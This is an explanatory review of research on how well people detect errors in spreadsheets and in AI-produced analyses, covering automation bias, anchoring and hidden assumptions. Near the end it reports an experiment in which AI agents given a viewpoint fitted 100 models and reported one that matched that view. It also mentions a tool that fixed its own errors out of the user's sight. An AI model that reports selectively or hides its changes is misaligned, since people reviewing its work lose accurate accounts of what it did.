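Aurigemma and Panko tested whether people catch accidental errors about as often as errors seeded by researchers. They used spreadsheets in which business students had forecast two years of profit for a maker of slow cookers, working from a written description of the company. The students had accidentally made 97 errors in 44 of these spreadsheets. Other students each inspected one spreadsheet, knowing only that it might or might not be correct. The inspectors found 56% of the errors, not far below the average for seeded errors.

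Error-checking software, by contrast, does much worse on natural errors than on planted ones. In one earlier test with planted errors, four programs scored between 27% and 84%. Aurigemma and Panko had five students run two programs over the slow-cooker forecasts, which gave 970 chances to flag an error, and only five of the flags were useful. The researchers used only the functions that flag suspicious cells, so the programs might have done better with their other tools. Even so, tests with planted errors seem to overstate the performance of software far more than that of people.

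Aurigemma and Panko classified 84% of the natural errors as planning errors, in which the modeller had the wrong idea before typing anything. Inspectors found 48% of these, compared with 69% of execution errors, in which the idea was right but the entry was wrong. The main faults of the strongest AI agents, misread instructions and poor judgment, resemble planning errors. So 48% may be a better guess than 63% for the share of errors a reviewer would find in a workbook from such an agent, even before accounting for any effect of knowing that an AI wrote it.

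The detection rates are probably too high because the spreadsheets were small. Participants had about half an hour or more to check a page or a few sheets, with enough errors to keep them interested. In a working model with one wrong formula per hundred, a reviewer may find nothing for an hour and start to skim. The lack of consequences could have raised or lowered the rates. A reviewer who is responsible for a valuation has more reason to be careful than a volunteer, but also has a deadline and other work.

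### Errors found in working spreadsheets

Most spreadsheets in use at companies contain errors. Nine studies since 1995 found errors in 84% of 163 working spreadsheets, according to Aurigemma and Panko. In the late 1990s, the accounting firms Coopers & Lybrand and KPMG inspected 23 and 22 spreadsheets respectively, and each found serious errors in 91%. Coopers & Lybrand counted an error only if it changed a final figure by at least 5%. The worst errors are less common. Two heads of British model-auditing practices told Panko that about 5% of the spreadsheets they audit contain what one of them called a "show stopper".

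These figures say how often inspectors found something. They don't give a detection rate, because nobody knows how many errors the inspectors missed.

*Errors in Operational Spreadsheets* (Powell, Baker and Lawson, 2009) describes the most fully documented inspection. The researchers trained students and recent graduates for about ten hours each, then had them examine 50 working spreadsheets containing 270,722 formulas. The inspectors ran two checking programs, reviewed all the remaining formulas and tried different inputs. They found wrong results in 43 of the 50 spreadsheets (86%). If hardcoded numbers and other poor practices also count as errors, the figure is 94%.

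Across the 50 spreadsheets, 0.9% of formulas were wrong, or 1.8% if poor practices are counted. Panko's average was higher, at 5.2%, but Powell and colleagues found that most of the spreadsheets behind it came from a single study of early drafts. Auditors in that study had raised "issues" about 6.9% of cells. An issue is not necessarily an error, and the modellers revised the drafts six times on average before finishing them. Without that study, Panko's average falls to 1.3%, although it then covers only 13 spreadsheets. Most of the 50 spreadsheets had wrong results in fewer than 2% of their formulas, but one had them in 17%.

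Panko thinks such inspections miss many errors. In *Improving Methodology in Spreadsheet Error Research*, he argues that most of them would count only as audits by the standards of software inspection. A single inspector checks a whole workbook, often without an explanation of what it should do, and researchers rarely test how many errors their method misses. Software teams read about 100 to 200 lines of code an hour because they find far fewer errors if they go faster. The inspectors in Powell's project spent an average of 3.25 hours per spreadsheet, including running the programs and writing up the errors. At the software pace, they could have read at most 650 formulas in that time, but the average workbook had about 5,400. Many of those would have been copies, which take little time to check, so the pace may have been reasonable for some workbooks and too fast for others.

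Powell and colleagues agree that they almost certainly undercounted errors. Their inspectors couldn't question the builders or check most of the input data, and they let a suspicious formula pass if they weren't sure it was wrong. The small number of omissions they found also suggests an undercount. Only seven of the 281 wrong results were omissions, all of them formulas that relied on a blank cell. In a laboratory experiment that Panko describes, where the researchers knew the correct answer, 31% of the errors were omissions. If the inspectors found 63% of the wrong formulas, as the average participant in an experiment did, the true error rate would be about 1.4% instead of 0.9%.

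Researchers could estimate how many errors remain in a workbook by having two people inspect it separately. Suppose one finds 12 errors, the other finds 10, and 8 are on both lists. The second person found 8 of the first person's 12, which suggests that the second person catches two thirds of the errors. The 10 errors that person found would then be two thirds of the total, so the workbook would contain 15. The two lists together contain 14 different errors, so about one remains. The estimate will be too low if both people tend to overlook the same errors.

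### Catching every error in a chain

In a calculation chain, one missed error can be enough to make the final figure wrong. If a workbook contains three errors and a reviewer has a 63% chance of catching each one, independent of the others, the chance of catching all three is 0.63 × 0.63 × 0.63, or 25%.

A second reviewer helps a lot if the two work independently. An error then escapes only if both miss it, which has a probability of 0.37 × 0.37, or about 14%. Together they catch each error with a probability of 86%, and all three with a probability of 64%. In general, if each of r reviewers has a chance d of catching an error, the chance that they catch all k errors is:

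(1 − (1 − d)ʳ)ᵏ

| Errors in the workbook | One reviewer | Two independent reviewers | Three independent reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 86% | 95% |
| 3 | 25% | 64% | 86% |
| 10 | 1% | 23% | 59% |

The 300-formula model described earlier, with a 1% error rate, also contains three errors on average. If one reviewer catches 63% of the errors and repairs each one correctly, the chance that the model contains any error falls from 95% to 67%. With two such reviewers working independently, it falls to 34%.

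All these results depend on the detection rate. If the errors are planning errors, of which people find 48%, the chance that one reviewer catches all three falls from 25% to 11%. Differences between reviewers raise the chance, but by less. If half the reviewers find 80% of errors and the other half find 46%, the average is still 63%, but a randomly chosen reviewer has a 30% chance of catching all three.

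### Why reviewers miss the same errors

Reviewers do not find errors independently of one another. Three independent reviewers who each find 63% of the errors should find 95% between them, but Panko's groups of three found 83%, which is less than the 86% expected from two independent reviewers.

The meetings were probably not why teams found fewer errors than expected. Bishop and McDaid took the results of students who had worked alone and combined them for every possible set of three. On average, a set had corrected 81% of the errors, compared with the 93% expected if the students had caught errors independently of one another. The gap was similar in the software experiment, where teams of three found 44% against an expected 54%.

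The main reason is that some errors are harder for every reviewer to find. Suppose that half the errors in a workbook are easy, with a 95% chance that a reviewer finds each one, and half are hard, with a 31% chance. One reviewer still finds 63% of the errors on average. Three reviewers will find practically all the easy errors but only 67% of the hard ones. Their overall rate is 84%, very close to what Panko's groups achieved. A second reviewer spends much of the time finding easy errors again. With these figures, two reviewers have a 44% chance of catching all three errors in a workbook, compared with 64% if every error had the same 63% chance of being found.

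Adding similar reviewers barely helps with the hardest errors. Only 2% of Anderson's participants found the date problem, so three of them together would have had about a 6% chance of finding it. Reviewers with the same training also tend to lack the same knowledge, and they may agree that some part of the workbook isn't worth checking, as Bishop and McDaid's professionals did with spelling. Without the original instructions, none of them will notice that the instructions were misread.

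### Confidence and results

People believe their spreadsheets are much more accurate than they are. In an experiment that Panko describes, students who had just built a spreadsheet estimated the chance that they had made an error. The median estimate was 10%, but 86% of them had made one. When the researchers later asked the class who thought they were among the 14% who had made no error, well over half raised their hands.

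The students in Panko's 1999 experiment were overconfident about their inspections when they worked alone. In Panko's *Hitting the Wall* (1996), students built a simple cost estimate for a wall and later checked their own work, after 20 minutes of instruction in how to find errors. Of the 19 students whose estimates were wrong, three (16%) found and corrected their errors, a much lower rate than when people check somebody else's spreadsheet. The group was small, and many of the errors were omissions, but the result supports the usual advice that modellers shouldn't be the only ones to check their own models.

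According to Panko, people are overconfident because they see the errors they correct but get no sign of the ones they miss. He also cites the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who describes how quick judgments feel certain whether or not they are right. For example, if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, about half of people immediately answer that the ball costs ten cents, when it costs five. A reviewer who glances at a familiar formula can likewise feel sure that it is right even if it is wrong.

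*Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development* (Panko, 2008) suggests that overconfidence may also explain why so many spreadsheets get little testing. Builders who think they have a 10% chance of an error see little reason to spend days looking for it. At a detection rate of 63%, finding five errors suggests that the workbook contained about eight, so about three remain.

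## Do people check less well when the draft comes from an AI?

In the experiments described so far, people checked other people's work. A reviewer who knows that an AI built the workbook may check it less carefully because of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated suggestion without enough scrutiny. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, people with this bias also discount information that contradicts the output. Some people instead distrust a figure because a computer produced it, which psychologists call algorithm aversion.

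Experiments have found both tendencies. In the most direct comparison, an AI label made teachers somewhat worse at correcting marks that were too low but had no clear effect on how well they corrected marks that were too high. The wrong mark influenced them more than the label did, since they stayed close to it even when they thought a colleague had given it.

### Checking figures against a source

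Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested a routine part of a reviewer's job, comparing a figure with its source. They showed 2,784 people in the United States ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a claim to mark right or wrong, such as that a company's 2020 emissions from its supply chain and other indirect sources were 533 tonnes "according to the AI". The researchers wrote the claims themselves, imitating mistakes that language models make on this task.

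The researchers varied three conditions at random. Half the participants saw three correct claims first, and the other half saw three wrong ones. Half had to type in the right value whenever they rejected a claim, while the others only had to mark it wrong. Half could earn a £0.75 bonus, on top of a £1.95 fee, by finishing in the most accurate 10%. The researchers then scored everyone on the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure.

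People who had to type in the right value rejected fewer claims, so they missed more wrong figures but also raised fewer false alarms. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, but this difference disappeared when the researchers controlled for age, sex and other characteristics.

Stable accuracy is only limited reassurance, because accuracy depends on how many of the figures are wrong. In this test four of the seven were wrong, so someone who rejected them all unread would have scored 57%. In a workbook where one formula in a hundred is wrong, a reviewer who rejects less will usually score higher, because most formulas are correct. Accuracy also counts a false alarm and a missed error equally, even though a missed error can change the price of a company and a false alarm takes only a few minutes to resolve.

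Neither the first three claims nor the bonus made a meaningful difference. The best predictor of performance was people's attitude to AI, which 1,230 participants had described in a survey a week earlier. People with a less favourable view were more accurate. They caught more of the wrong figures but also rejected more of the right ones. Beck and colleagues chart this pattern but don't state its size, and more than half the participants have no attitude score. Sceptics may also differ from enthusiasts in ways the survey didn't measure, such as how careful they are.

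Participants caught 82% of typing errors and 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that broke the rules for what counts as an emission. This last kind resembles the misread instructions common in work by the strongest AI agents. The experiment used only ten tables, so one confusing table could shift these percentages a lot. It also had no group that worked without AI suggestions, so it can't show whether the suggestions made people worse at catching errors.

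### The same wrong mark under two labels

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, isolated the effect of telling people that a mark came from an algorithm. They gave 1,339 teachers in Greece a student exercise already marked 5 out of 10 and asked what mark it deserved. Some teachers read that a colleague had given the 5, and others that an algorithmic grading system had. The exercise had five answers, and a list stated which were correct. Four were correct in the harsh version, so the fair mark was 8, and one was correct in the lenient version, so the fair mark was 2. The table shows how far the teachers' own marks were from the fair mark, on average.

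| | Mark from a colleague | Mark from an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Harsh (fair mark 8) | 1.39 points | 1.59 points |
| Lenient (fair mark 2) | 1.94 points | 1.82 points |

In the harsh version, the gap was 14% larger under the AI label. After adjusting for the teachers' age, education, experience and other characteristics, the researchers estimated the difference at 0.30 points, or 22%, with an uncertainty range of 0.10 to 0.50. In the lenient version they found no significant difference, but that estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. A combined analysis did find that the label's effect differed between the two versions.

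The harsh mark of 5 was three points below the fair one, so the average teacher corrected a little over half of the error when the mark came from a colleague and a little under half when it came from an AI.

Megalokonomou's explanation, in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, is that people take strictness as a sign of competence and see a lenient AI as less competent. The evidence for this is weak because the teachers rated the grader's ability only after giving their own marks, and in both versions they rated human graders as more able than algorithms. People may also care about the direction of an error only when the direction means something to them. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, non-experts doing a simulated medical task followed an AI equally often whether it tended to raise false alarms or to miss cases.

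The label's effect was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology. It was small and not statistically significant among teachers of mathematics, science and computing. Goulas and colleagues advise caution about these comparisons because some of the groups' margins of error overlap.

Marking is like checking a calculation in that the reviewer sees a finished number and the material it should follow from. But this task was far easier than checking a workbook, because the only step left was to add up four correct answers at two points each. Some teachers may also have chosen a mark other than 8 for reasons they considered fair, such as the student's effort, whereas a loan payment has one right value.

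Assumptions are more like marks, because they can be too cautious or too generous. If people take strictness for competence, a reviewer might question an AI's forecast of 10% growth but accept an equally unfounded forecast of 1%. As a rough guess, if workbook reviewers' corrections fell by the same proportion as the teachers' did, the 48% detection rate for planning errors would fall to about 40%. The results for mathematics and science teachers suggest that the drop could also be close to zero.

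### Starting from the number on the page

People who see a number before they have formed a view tend to start from it and adjust too little. Psychologists call this anchoring, and it affects experts too. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 40 mammograms with AI suggestions, which were deliberately wrong for 12 of the mammograms. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

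The same paper describes a study by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the medical advice, but some of it carried an AI label. Wrong advice made doctors less accurate whether or not it carried that label. So a wrong figure can mislead a reviewer who has no special faith in AI.

People seem to resist an AI's errors better when they have already worked out their own answer. In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), 12 people with teaching experience scored 12 teaching videos, then saw an AI's scores and reasons. The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points on a five-point scale. They warned participants that the assistant could be wrong, but didn't tell them about the planted errors. Participants disagreed with 44% of the 26 planted errors and with only 10% of the AI's correct scores. They caught 29% of the two-point errors and 55% of the four-point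 ones.

The experts changed their own scores only about a fifth of the time, whether the AI was right or wrong. That protected them from most of the planted errors, but they also often ignored good advice. A manager who receives a finished valuation usually lacks this protection because they have no figure of their own.

### Saving effort

In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), an interview study of people who work with AI agents, participants said they checked less when they were short of time, when little was at stake or when the task bored them. One said of rushed work, "I am more mindless because I just need to get it done." Some participants kept prompting the agent and approving its actions but looked only at whether the result seemed plausible.

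Participants in Beck's experiment rejected fewer claims when they had to type a number for each rejection, and they may have been saving effort in the same way. Correcting a calculation chain takes much more work than typing a number, because a reviewer who changes an early cell also has to check everything that depends on it and may have to reopen a conclusion that colleagues have already seen.

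If effort is the main cause, people with a stake in the result should show less automation bias, and there is some evidence that they do. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used online workers judging matters they knew little about, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. The four that found no bias all used experts on tasks from their own field, and studies that did find bias in such experts found a weaker one. Dratsch's radiologists are an exception, since they were also experts doing a familiar task, although no patient's treatment depended on their answers.

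Reviewers may also put in less effort because they did not do the original work. *Inheriting Versus Developing Data Analytic Tests and Auditors' Professional Skepticism* (2026) found that auditors are less sceptical when they inherit a data test than when they build it themselves, apparently because they feel less ownership of it. According to AlphaGalileo's *Study Finds Blind Spot for Auditors Who Use Tech-Based Fraud Tests*, a short memo on how the test came about helps substantially, but not as much as having built the test.

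This is compatible with Panko's finding that people catch few of the errors in their own spreadsheets, because builders can be overconfident and still know better than a newcomer where their work is weak. Someone who reviews an AI's workbook lacks the builder's knowledge and often has no colleague to ask.

Letting an AI do the work may also reduce people's motivation in later tasks. Holmstrom and Peters predict this for auditors in *How Does Generative AI Automation Affect Auditors' Motivation and Judgment Quality?* and propose two experiments to test it.

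### Polish that no longer signals care

Mismatched formats and missing labels in a colleague's workbook give the reviewer a reason to look harder. Tidying a workbook takes a person time, so tidiness is some indication of how much care went into the rest. An AI agent produces tidy work with almost no effort, whether or not its answers are right, as the workbooks in Poeltl's tests showed. *The AI revolution in accounting is real so is the new risk*, an opinion article in Accounting Today, similarly argues that a junior auditor who is unsure will often say so, while an AI may write with equal confidence whether it is right or wrong.

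ICAEW's *Testing Gen AI platforms*, from September 2025, gives an example from audit planning. Anthropic's Claude rated a client as low risk, citing the client's long relationship with the auditor and no evidence of weak controls. It overlooked a new finance director and high turnover among the finance staff, both of which can point to weak controls. The models tested are now old, but their output already looked polished.

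These examples show that polished work can be wrong, but not how much polish lowers the detection rate. To measure that, researchers would have to give reviewers the same errors in a tidy workbook and an untidy one. The nearest evidence is about tools that look sophisticated. Accounting Today's *How good they think their tools are can impact auditor judgment* describes a study in which 84 auditors judged whether a client had put a reasonable value on a business unit. Those using tools they considered more sophisticated were more likely to lean towards the answer they thought their supervisors wanted.

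### When errors become rare

A better AI makes fewer errors, so the reviewer goes longer without finding one. Research on visual search suggests that the reviewer then becomes more likely to miss the errors that remain. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, people searched images for a target. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, they missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

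Later studies have also found this low-prevalence effect outside the laboratory. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence from trained radiologists, airport security staff and drivers watching for hazards, and describes the effect as stubborn. Boredom may be part of the cause. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people searching for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of trials, and attributed most misses of rare targets to wandering attention.

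People also tend to give the answer that is usually right. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) analysed an experiment in which students sorted images of blood cells into cancerous and healthy. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51% of the cancerous ones. Using the majority view of several students made the result slightly worse. If each of three independent reviewers has a 49% chance of spotting an error, at least two of them will spot it only 48% of the time. At least one will spot it 87% of the time, so a second or third reviewer helps only if somebody follows up errors that just one person has reported.

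Rewards can help if they favour finding rare targets. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, unequal rewards for different targets helped people find the rare ones, although a target's frequency still mattered more than its reward. Beck's bonus, which had no effect, rewarded overall accuracy, so people earned no more for catching a wrong figure than for accepting a right one.

In *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, participants checked boxes that a simulated AI had supposedly drawn around target letters in an image. The fewer errors the AI made, the more likely participants were to accept a box around the wrong letter.

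Fewer errors can remain after review even when the reviewer catches a smaller share of them. Suppose that an AI produces 1,000 figures and that Wolfe's miss rates apply. If half the figures are wrong, the reviewer misses 7% of 500 errors, so 35 remain. If 1% are wrong, the reviewer misses 30% of ten errors, so three remain. The final work has far fewer errors in the second case, but the reviewer removed only seven, compared with 465 in the first.

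These miss rates may not apply to checking formulas, because someone searching an image usually knows what the target looks like, while a reviewer has to recognise many kinds of error. Still, the rates are another reason to think that reviewers would catch a smaller share of the errors in a good AI draft than in error-filled laboratory spreadsheets, whether or not they trust AI.

### Auditors who discount an AI's evidence

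The best-known evidence of algorithm aversion among accountants comes from *Man Versus Machine* (Commerford, Dennis and colleagues, 2022). An earlier version, *Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence*, describes the experiment in detail. In it, 170 auditors from the four largest accounting firms, with an average of four years' experience, each reviewed the amount a fictional bank had set aside for bad loans. The audit firm's own evidence suggested that the bank had set aside too little and overstated its earnings by $28 million. Some auditors read that this evidence came from the firm's human specialists, and others read that it came from the firm's AI system.

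The researchers also varied whether the bank had valued the property behind its loans by applying market data uniformly or by relying on its loan officers' judgment. When the bank used market data, auditors with evidence from human specialists proposed an average correction of $19.8 million, while those with the same evidence from the AI proposed $11.2 million. When the bank relied on its loan officers, the averages were $22.1 million and $19.9 million, a difference that was not statistically significant.

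The bank's market data looked objective, but the bank had used only the two most favourable of three available price indices. The auditors who discounted the AI's evidence were therefore more willing to accept a biased estimate. The result isn't very robust. The researchers excluded 29 auditors who had misremembered details of the case, and when those auditors are included, the effect of the evidence's source no longer differs significantly between the two versions.

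More recent work suggests that some auditors discount AI because it threatens their standing. *Study: How self-affirmation helps auditors use AI-supported advice* (Moone, 2026) reports two experiments with experienced auditors in the Netherlands. Those who had just written about their weakest professional skill discounted good AI-supported advice more than those who had written about their strongest. In an article for the Illinois CPA Society (2026), the researchers add that auditors who discounted the advice were more likely to accept aggressive estimates from management.

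### When people defer and when they discount

In these audit experiments, the AI challenged a figure the client had already put forward, while in the experiments by Beck and Goulas, the AI's figure was the draft. In both situations, people tended to stay near the figure they were given to review. This would explain much of the apparent conflict, and it suggests that a person reviewing an AI-built workbook is more likely to trust it too much than too little. The same person might dismiss an AI's objections to a workbook a colleague built.

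Familiarity with AI also matters. The Wisconsin School of Business describes an experiment in which 115 financial executives responded to an auditor's valuation of a patent. Those whose companies used AI moved closer to the auditor's figure when it came from an AI than when it came from a person. The others trusted the two sources almost equally. Companies that use AI may employ people who already favoured it, so using AI may not have caused the difference.

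When a value was hard to measure, auditors relied more on an algorithm that learns from new data than on a fixed one, according to research by Ulla and Commerford described in Gies Business (2025). Many assumptions in a forecast are also hard to measure, and reviewers may well think that current AI systems can learn.

People can give AI advice too little weight in general and still follow it when it is wrong. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that radiologists gave AI predictions less weight than they should have, and that the predictions did not improve their performance on average. The radiologists also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own information, although both may rest on the same scan. A reviewer makes a similar mistake when they count an AI's figure and their own impression of it as separate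 pieces of evidence.

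## Why do reviewers miss assumptions?

A reviewer who distrusts the AI completely can still overlook a buried assumption. The rest of the model is built on the assumption, so it rarely conflicts with anything on the sheet, whereas a wrong formula often conflicts with something such as its label or the formula next to it. To question the assumption, the reviewer has to realise that there was a choice and think of another option.

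### Where assumptions hide

A hardcoded number is the easiest assumption to find. Suppose a budget formula multiplies salaries by 1.12 to add 12% for the employer's pension and insurance contributions. If the true rate is 15% and salaries total $2 million, the budget is $60,000 too low. The sheet shows only the result, $2.24 million, so the reviewer has to open the cell, notice the 1.12 and find out where it came from.

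Other assumptions come from a function's default behaviour, so nothing in the formula looks suspicious. Excel's AVERAGE function skips empty cells. If three shops sold 100, 80 and 60 units and a fourth was shut and left its cell blank, the function returns 80. Counting the closed shop as zero gives 60. A manager who multiplies the function's average by four shops would get 320 units instead of 240. The NPV function's rule about dates is another such default, and it can put a valuation 201 days too early. To catch these assumptions, the reviewer has to know the function's rule and check whether it matters for the data.

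An agent may also choose or exclude data. Suppose it uses 1,000 orders to work out how often deliveries are late. It drops 200 orders that have no delivery date and finds that 40 of the other 800 were late, or 5%. If 100 of the dropped orders never arrived and the other 100 arrived on time, the true figure is 14%. Every formula after the filter is correct. To catch the error, the reviewer would have to compare the number of rows before and after each step, then look at the rows that were dropped.

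The choice of method can reverse a conclusion. In *Vibe Visualizing*, Lee, Ward and colleagues (2026) had 20 people with no training in data visualisation make charts with ChatGPT. Two of them got charts of film budgets and revenues over time that looked almost identical but showed opposite trends. ChatGPT had averaged each year's figures for one chart and added them up for the other. If an industry goes from ten films at $50 million each to 30 films at $30 million each, the average budget falls by 40% while total spending rises by 80%. Both figures are correct, so a reviewer has to try the other method to learn that the choice matters.

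Assumptions are hardest to see when they come from leaving something out. Suppose a business has 1,000 subscribers and gains 50 a month. A forecast that ignores cancellations reaches 1,600 after a year. If 5% of subscribers cancel each month, the business loses 50 and gains 50, so it stays at 1,000. The forecast has no cancellation cell to inspect, so the reviewer has to know what such a forecast should contain and check whether anything is missing.

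### What an AI's report leaves out

AI systems make many choices that nobody asked for. *AssumptionMiner* (2026) covers 180 pieces of AI-written code. Every task involved at least two assumptions that the instructions didn't state and the AI didn't report, and the average was 3.8. These assumptions were about programming, such as data formats and error handling, so a financial model could have more or fewer.

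An AI's written report discloses only some of the choices in its analysis. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) compared code with written reports for 204 AI analyses and 19 human ones, all of the same data. From the reports alone, the study's software recovered about 64% of the decisions in the AI's code and 53% of those in the human teams' code. Only 7% to 9% of decisions went unmentioned, so the reports presumably described many others too vaguely to identify. When a report mentioned a decision, the description matched the code 92% of the time for AI and 85% for people.

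On this evidence, an AI's report leaves out no more than a colleague's would, though the comparison is rough because it covers one dataset, one AI model and very few human analyses. In both cases, someone who reads only the report would miss more than a third of the decisions behind the analysis.

### Professionals who knew there were mistakes

Disclosing a choice helps only if the reader can judge it. In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, Virk and Liu (2025) tested this with ten marketing and sales professionals with no professional experience in programming or data science. The researchers gave an AI model eight tasks based on 27 weeks of data from a fictional TV company, such as explaining sudden peaks in sales. Participants read plain-language accounts of the AI's methods and results, without the code. The researchers checked these accounts against the code and corrected them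 where necessary.

A highlighted note on each task warned participants that the AI often made mistakes and that some might be hard to notice. They had to restate the AI's methods in their own words, then list any shortcomings, including missing steps. The three best performers earned a $6 bonus on top of the $8 fee.

Even so, the group didn't find any flaw consistently. Only one participant noticed many of the flaws, and some that could have led to a bad decision were missed by all ten.

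A lack of technical knowledge only partly explains why reviewers miss assumptions. Of the flaws participants found, 72% involved technical content, but they missed others that they could have spotted with only marketing knowledge or common sense. Most didn't notice that the AI's explanation of the sales peaks ignored the time of year. When the AI looked for the best levels of advertising and other factors, it considered only levels within the company's past range, and nobody pointed out that the company could spend more than it ever had.

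Participants noticed faults in what the AI had written more often than they noticed what it had left out. In one task, the AI had to add variables that would help predict sales. It omitted the delayed effect of advertising, among other things, and none of the ten participants named a missing variable.

Virk and Liu suspected that readers overlooked the AI's decisions because long paragraphs obscured them, or because the readers couldn't think of alternatives. They recruited 18 more professionals and gave each four analyses set out in clear steps, and four that also listed two alternatives for each step.

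The clear steps made a substantial difference to only one flaw. The task asked how much sales would rise at the best price between $800 and $1,200, and the AI had tried only $1,000. Five of ten people noticed this in the first survey, eight of nine did with clear steps, and four of nine did with steps and alternatives. These groups are very small. If the steps had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the one between five of ten and eight of nine about one time in seven.

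The alternatives may have distracted people from a simple mistake, since many were other statistical techniques that the participants couldn't assess. On four other tasks, though, people who saw alternatives found the most flaws, usually ones unrelated to the alternatives. Virk and Liu think the alternatives may have encouraged people to think harder, but they describe the evidence as early.

The AI model was Llama-3.1-70B, a 2024 model, and current systems would probably avoid some of these flaws. The second survey also used newly generated analyses, so its participants judged slightly different text from the first ten. Several people wanted charts and concrete figures, which might have helped them. But the participants had been warned, paid and told to look for missing steps, which is more than most managers get when they receive an AI's analysis.

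### Checking the procedure and checking the data

Trained analysts can also read the code and examine the data. For an early study of how they do this, *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?*, Gu, Shang and colleagues (2024) watched 22 professionals at a large software company check work by OpenAI's Code Interpreter. The analysts had the AI's explanation, its code and tables showing the data at each stage.

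Reviewers started 41 of 52 checks with the procedure, asking what the AI had done. They noticed a possible problem 31 times, and in 17 of those cases they turned to the data and asked whether it made sense.

Starting with the procedure works well for catching wrong formulas but less well for buried assumptions. One task was to find how many items customers had bought in November and returned. The client wanted the number of different products, but the AI counted units. If customers had returned five units of two products, the AI would have reported 5 instead of 2. One analyst looked through the original data but relied on the AI's explanation and code to work out what the answer should be. The AI's figure matched, so the analyst accepted it.

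Another task asked for the five best-rated Nivea products, and the AI left out everything sold under the brand name "Nivea Men". One analyst discovered this by looking through the data table, where the second name appeared. The AI's procedure for finding products called "Nivea" would have looked fine to someone who didn't know about "Nivea Men".

Reviewers outside a study may not look closely at either the procedure or the data. In *Vibe Analysis* (2026), 18 people who make data visualisations for work described how they check an AI's results. Eight looked for visible errors, five checked a few data points and five compared summary figures, such as the minimum and maximum. Only two read the code. The beginners in *Vibe Visualizing* tried to verify the data or calculations just three times in 60 sessions. Looking for visible errors can easily miss a buried assumption, because the resulting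 chart usually looks normal.

Some analysts recognise the problem but find that checking takes too much work. Guo, Mohanty and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Interaction Modes and User Agency in Human-LLM Collaboration*, interviewed nine data scientists who had tried two AI tools. One liked the speed but didn't know how to trust an answer "without actually redoing all the work myself". One of the tools also fixed most of its own errors out of the user's sight. Such a fix can introduce a buried assumption, for instance if the AI gets past an error by deleting the rows that caused it.

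### Errors that are hard to prove

Even a reviewer who notices a doubtful assumption may not get it changed. Panko and Halverson (1996), in *Are Two Heads Better than One (At Reducing Spreadsheet Errors)?*, distinguish two kinds of logic error. A Eureka error, such as a cost subtracted twice, is easy to prove once somebody points it out. A Cassandra error, named after the Greek prophet whom nobody believed, is hard to demonstrate to colleagues even if the person who spots it is right.

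Panko and Halverson had 132 business students build a profit forecast from a written description. Students who worked alone made errors in 5.6% of cells, compared with 3.8% for pairs and 1.9% for groups of four. The groups were very good at avoiding omissions and quite good at dealing with Eureka errors, but not good at eliminating Cassandra errors. They also missed typing mistakes, because the others were often looking away when one member entered a formula. Groups of four still had an error in 64% of their spreadsheets, though there were only 11 of these groups.

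The groups did well with omissions, even though reviewers tend to miss them. This may be because the students were building a model together, with the description in front of them, so anyone could ask about a cost that hadn't been included yet. A reviewer who receives a finished model has less reason to think about what else it could have included.

Disputed assumptions are Cassandra errors, which a reviewer can notice but struggle to prove. Suppose a modeller assumes revenue will grow by 10% a year and a reviewer thinks 4% is more likely. After ten years, every $100 of revenue becomes $259 at the higher rate and $148 at the lower one. The modeller can point to last year's growth of 11% and the reviewer to the industry average of 4%, but nothing in the workbook shows who is right, and they may not find out for years. A reviewer who finds a misplaced cell reference can show the modeller the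 cell, but one who doubts a growth rate has to start an argument they may lose, so they may let the number pass.

Experts often disagree about such choices too. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) asked people with PhD-level training in statistics or related fields whether each of 40 AI-written analyses contained an error so serious that nobody should trust its estimate. Three reviewers judged each analysis, and their agreement scored 0.30 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A reviewer who objects to a method can therefore easily find that two equally qualified colleagues accept it. At least two of the three reviewers found no serious error in 31 of the 40 analyses.

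### Many answers from one dataset

Those 40 analyses came from an experiment in which AI agents drew opposite conclusions from the same data. Miao and colleagues gave agents four research questions, such as whether immigration affects public support for the welfare state. They assigned one view to some agents and the opposite view to others, but asked all of them to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models and chose one to report.

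Agents with a pro-immigration view tended to report that immigration increases support for welfare, and those with an anti-immigration view tended to report that it reduces support. The gap between them was 72% as large as the gap between human research teams with opposing views who had studied the same data. An AI reviewer passed 137 of the 160 final analyses across the four questions, with no significant difference between opposing views. Both the human and the AI reviewers saw a summary of the chosen model, with about as much detail as a published article, so they couldn't tell that the agent had tried 99 other models.

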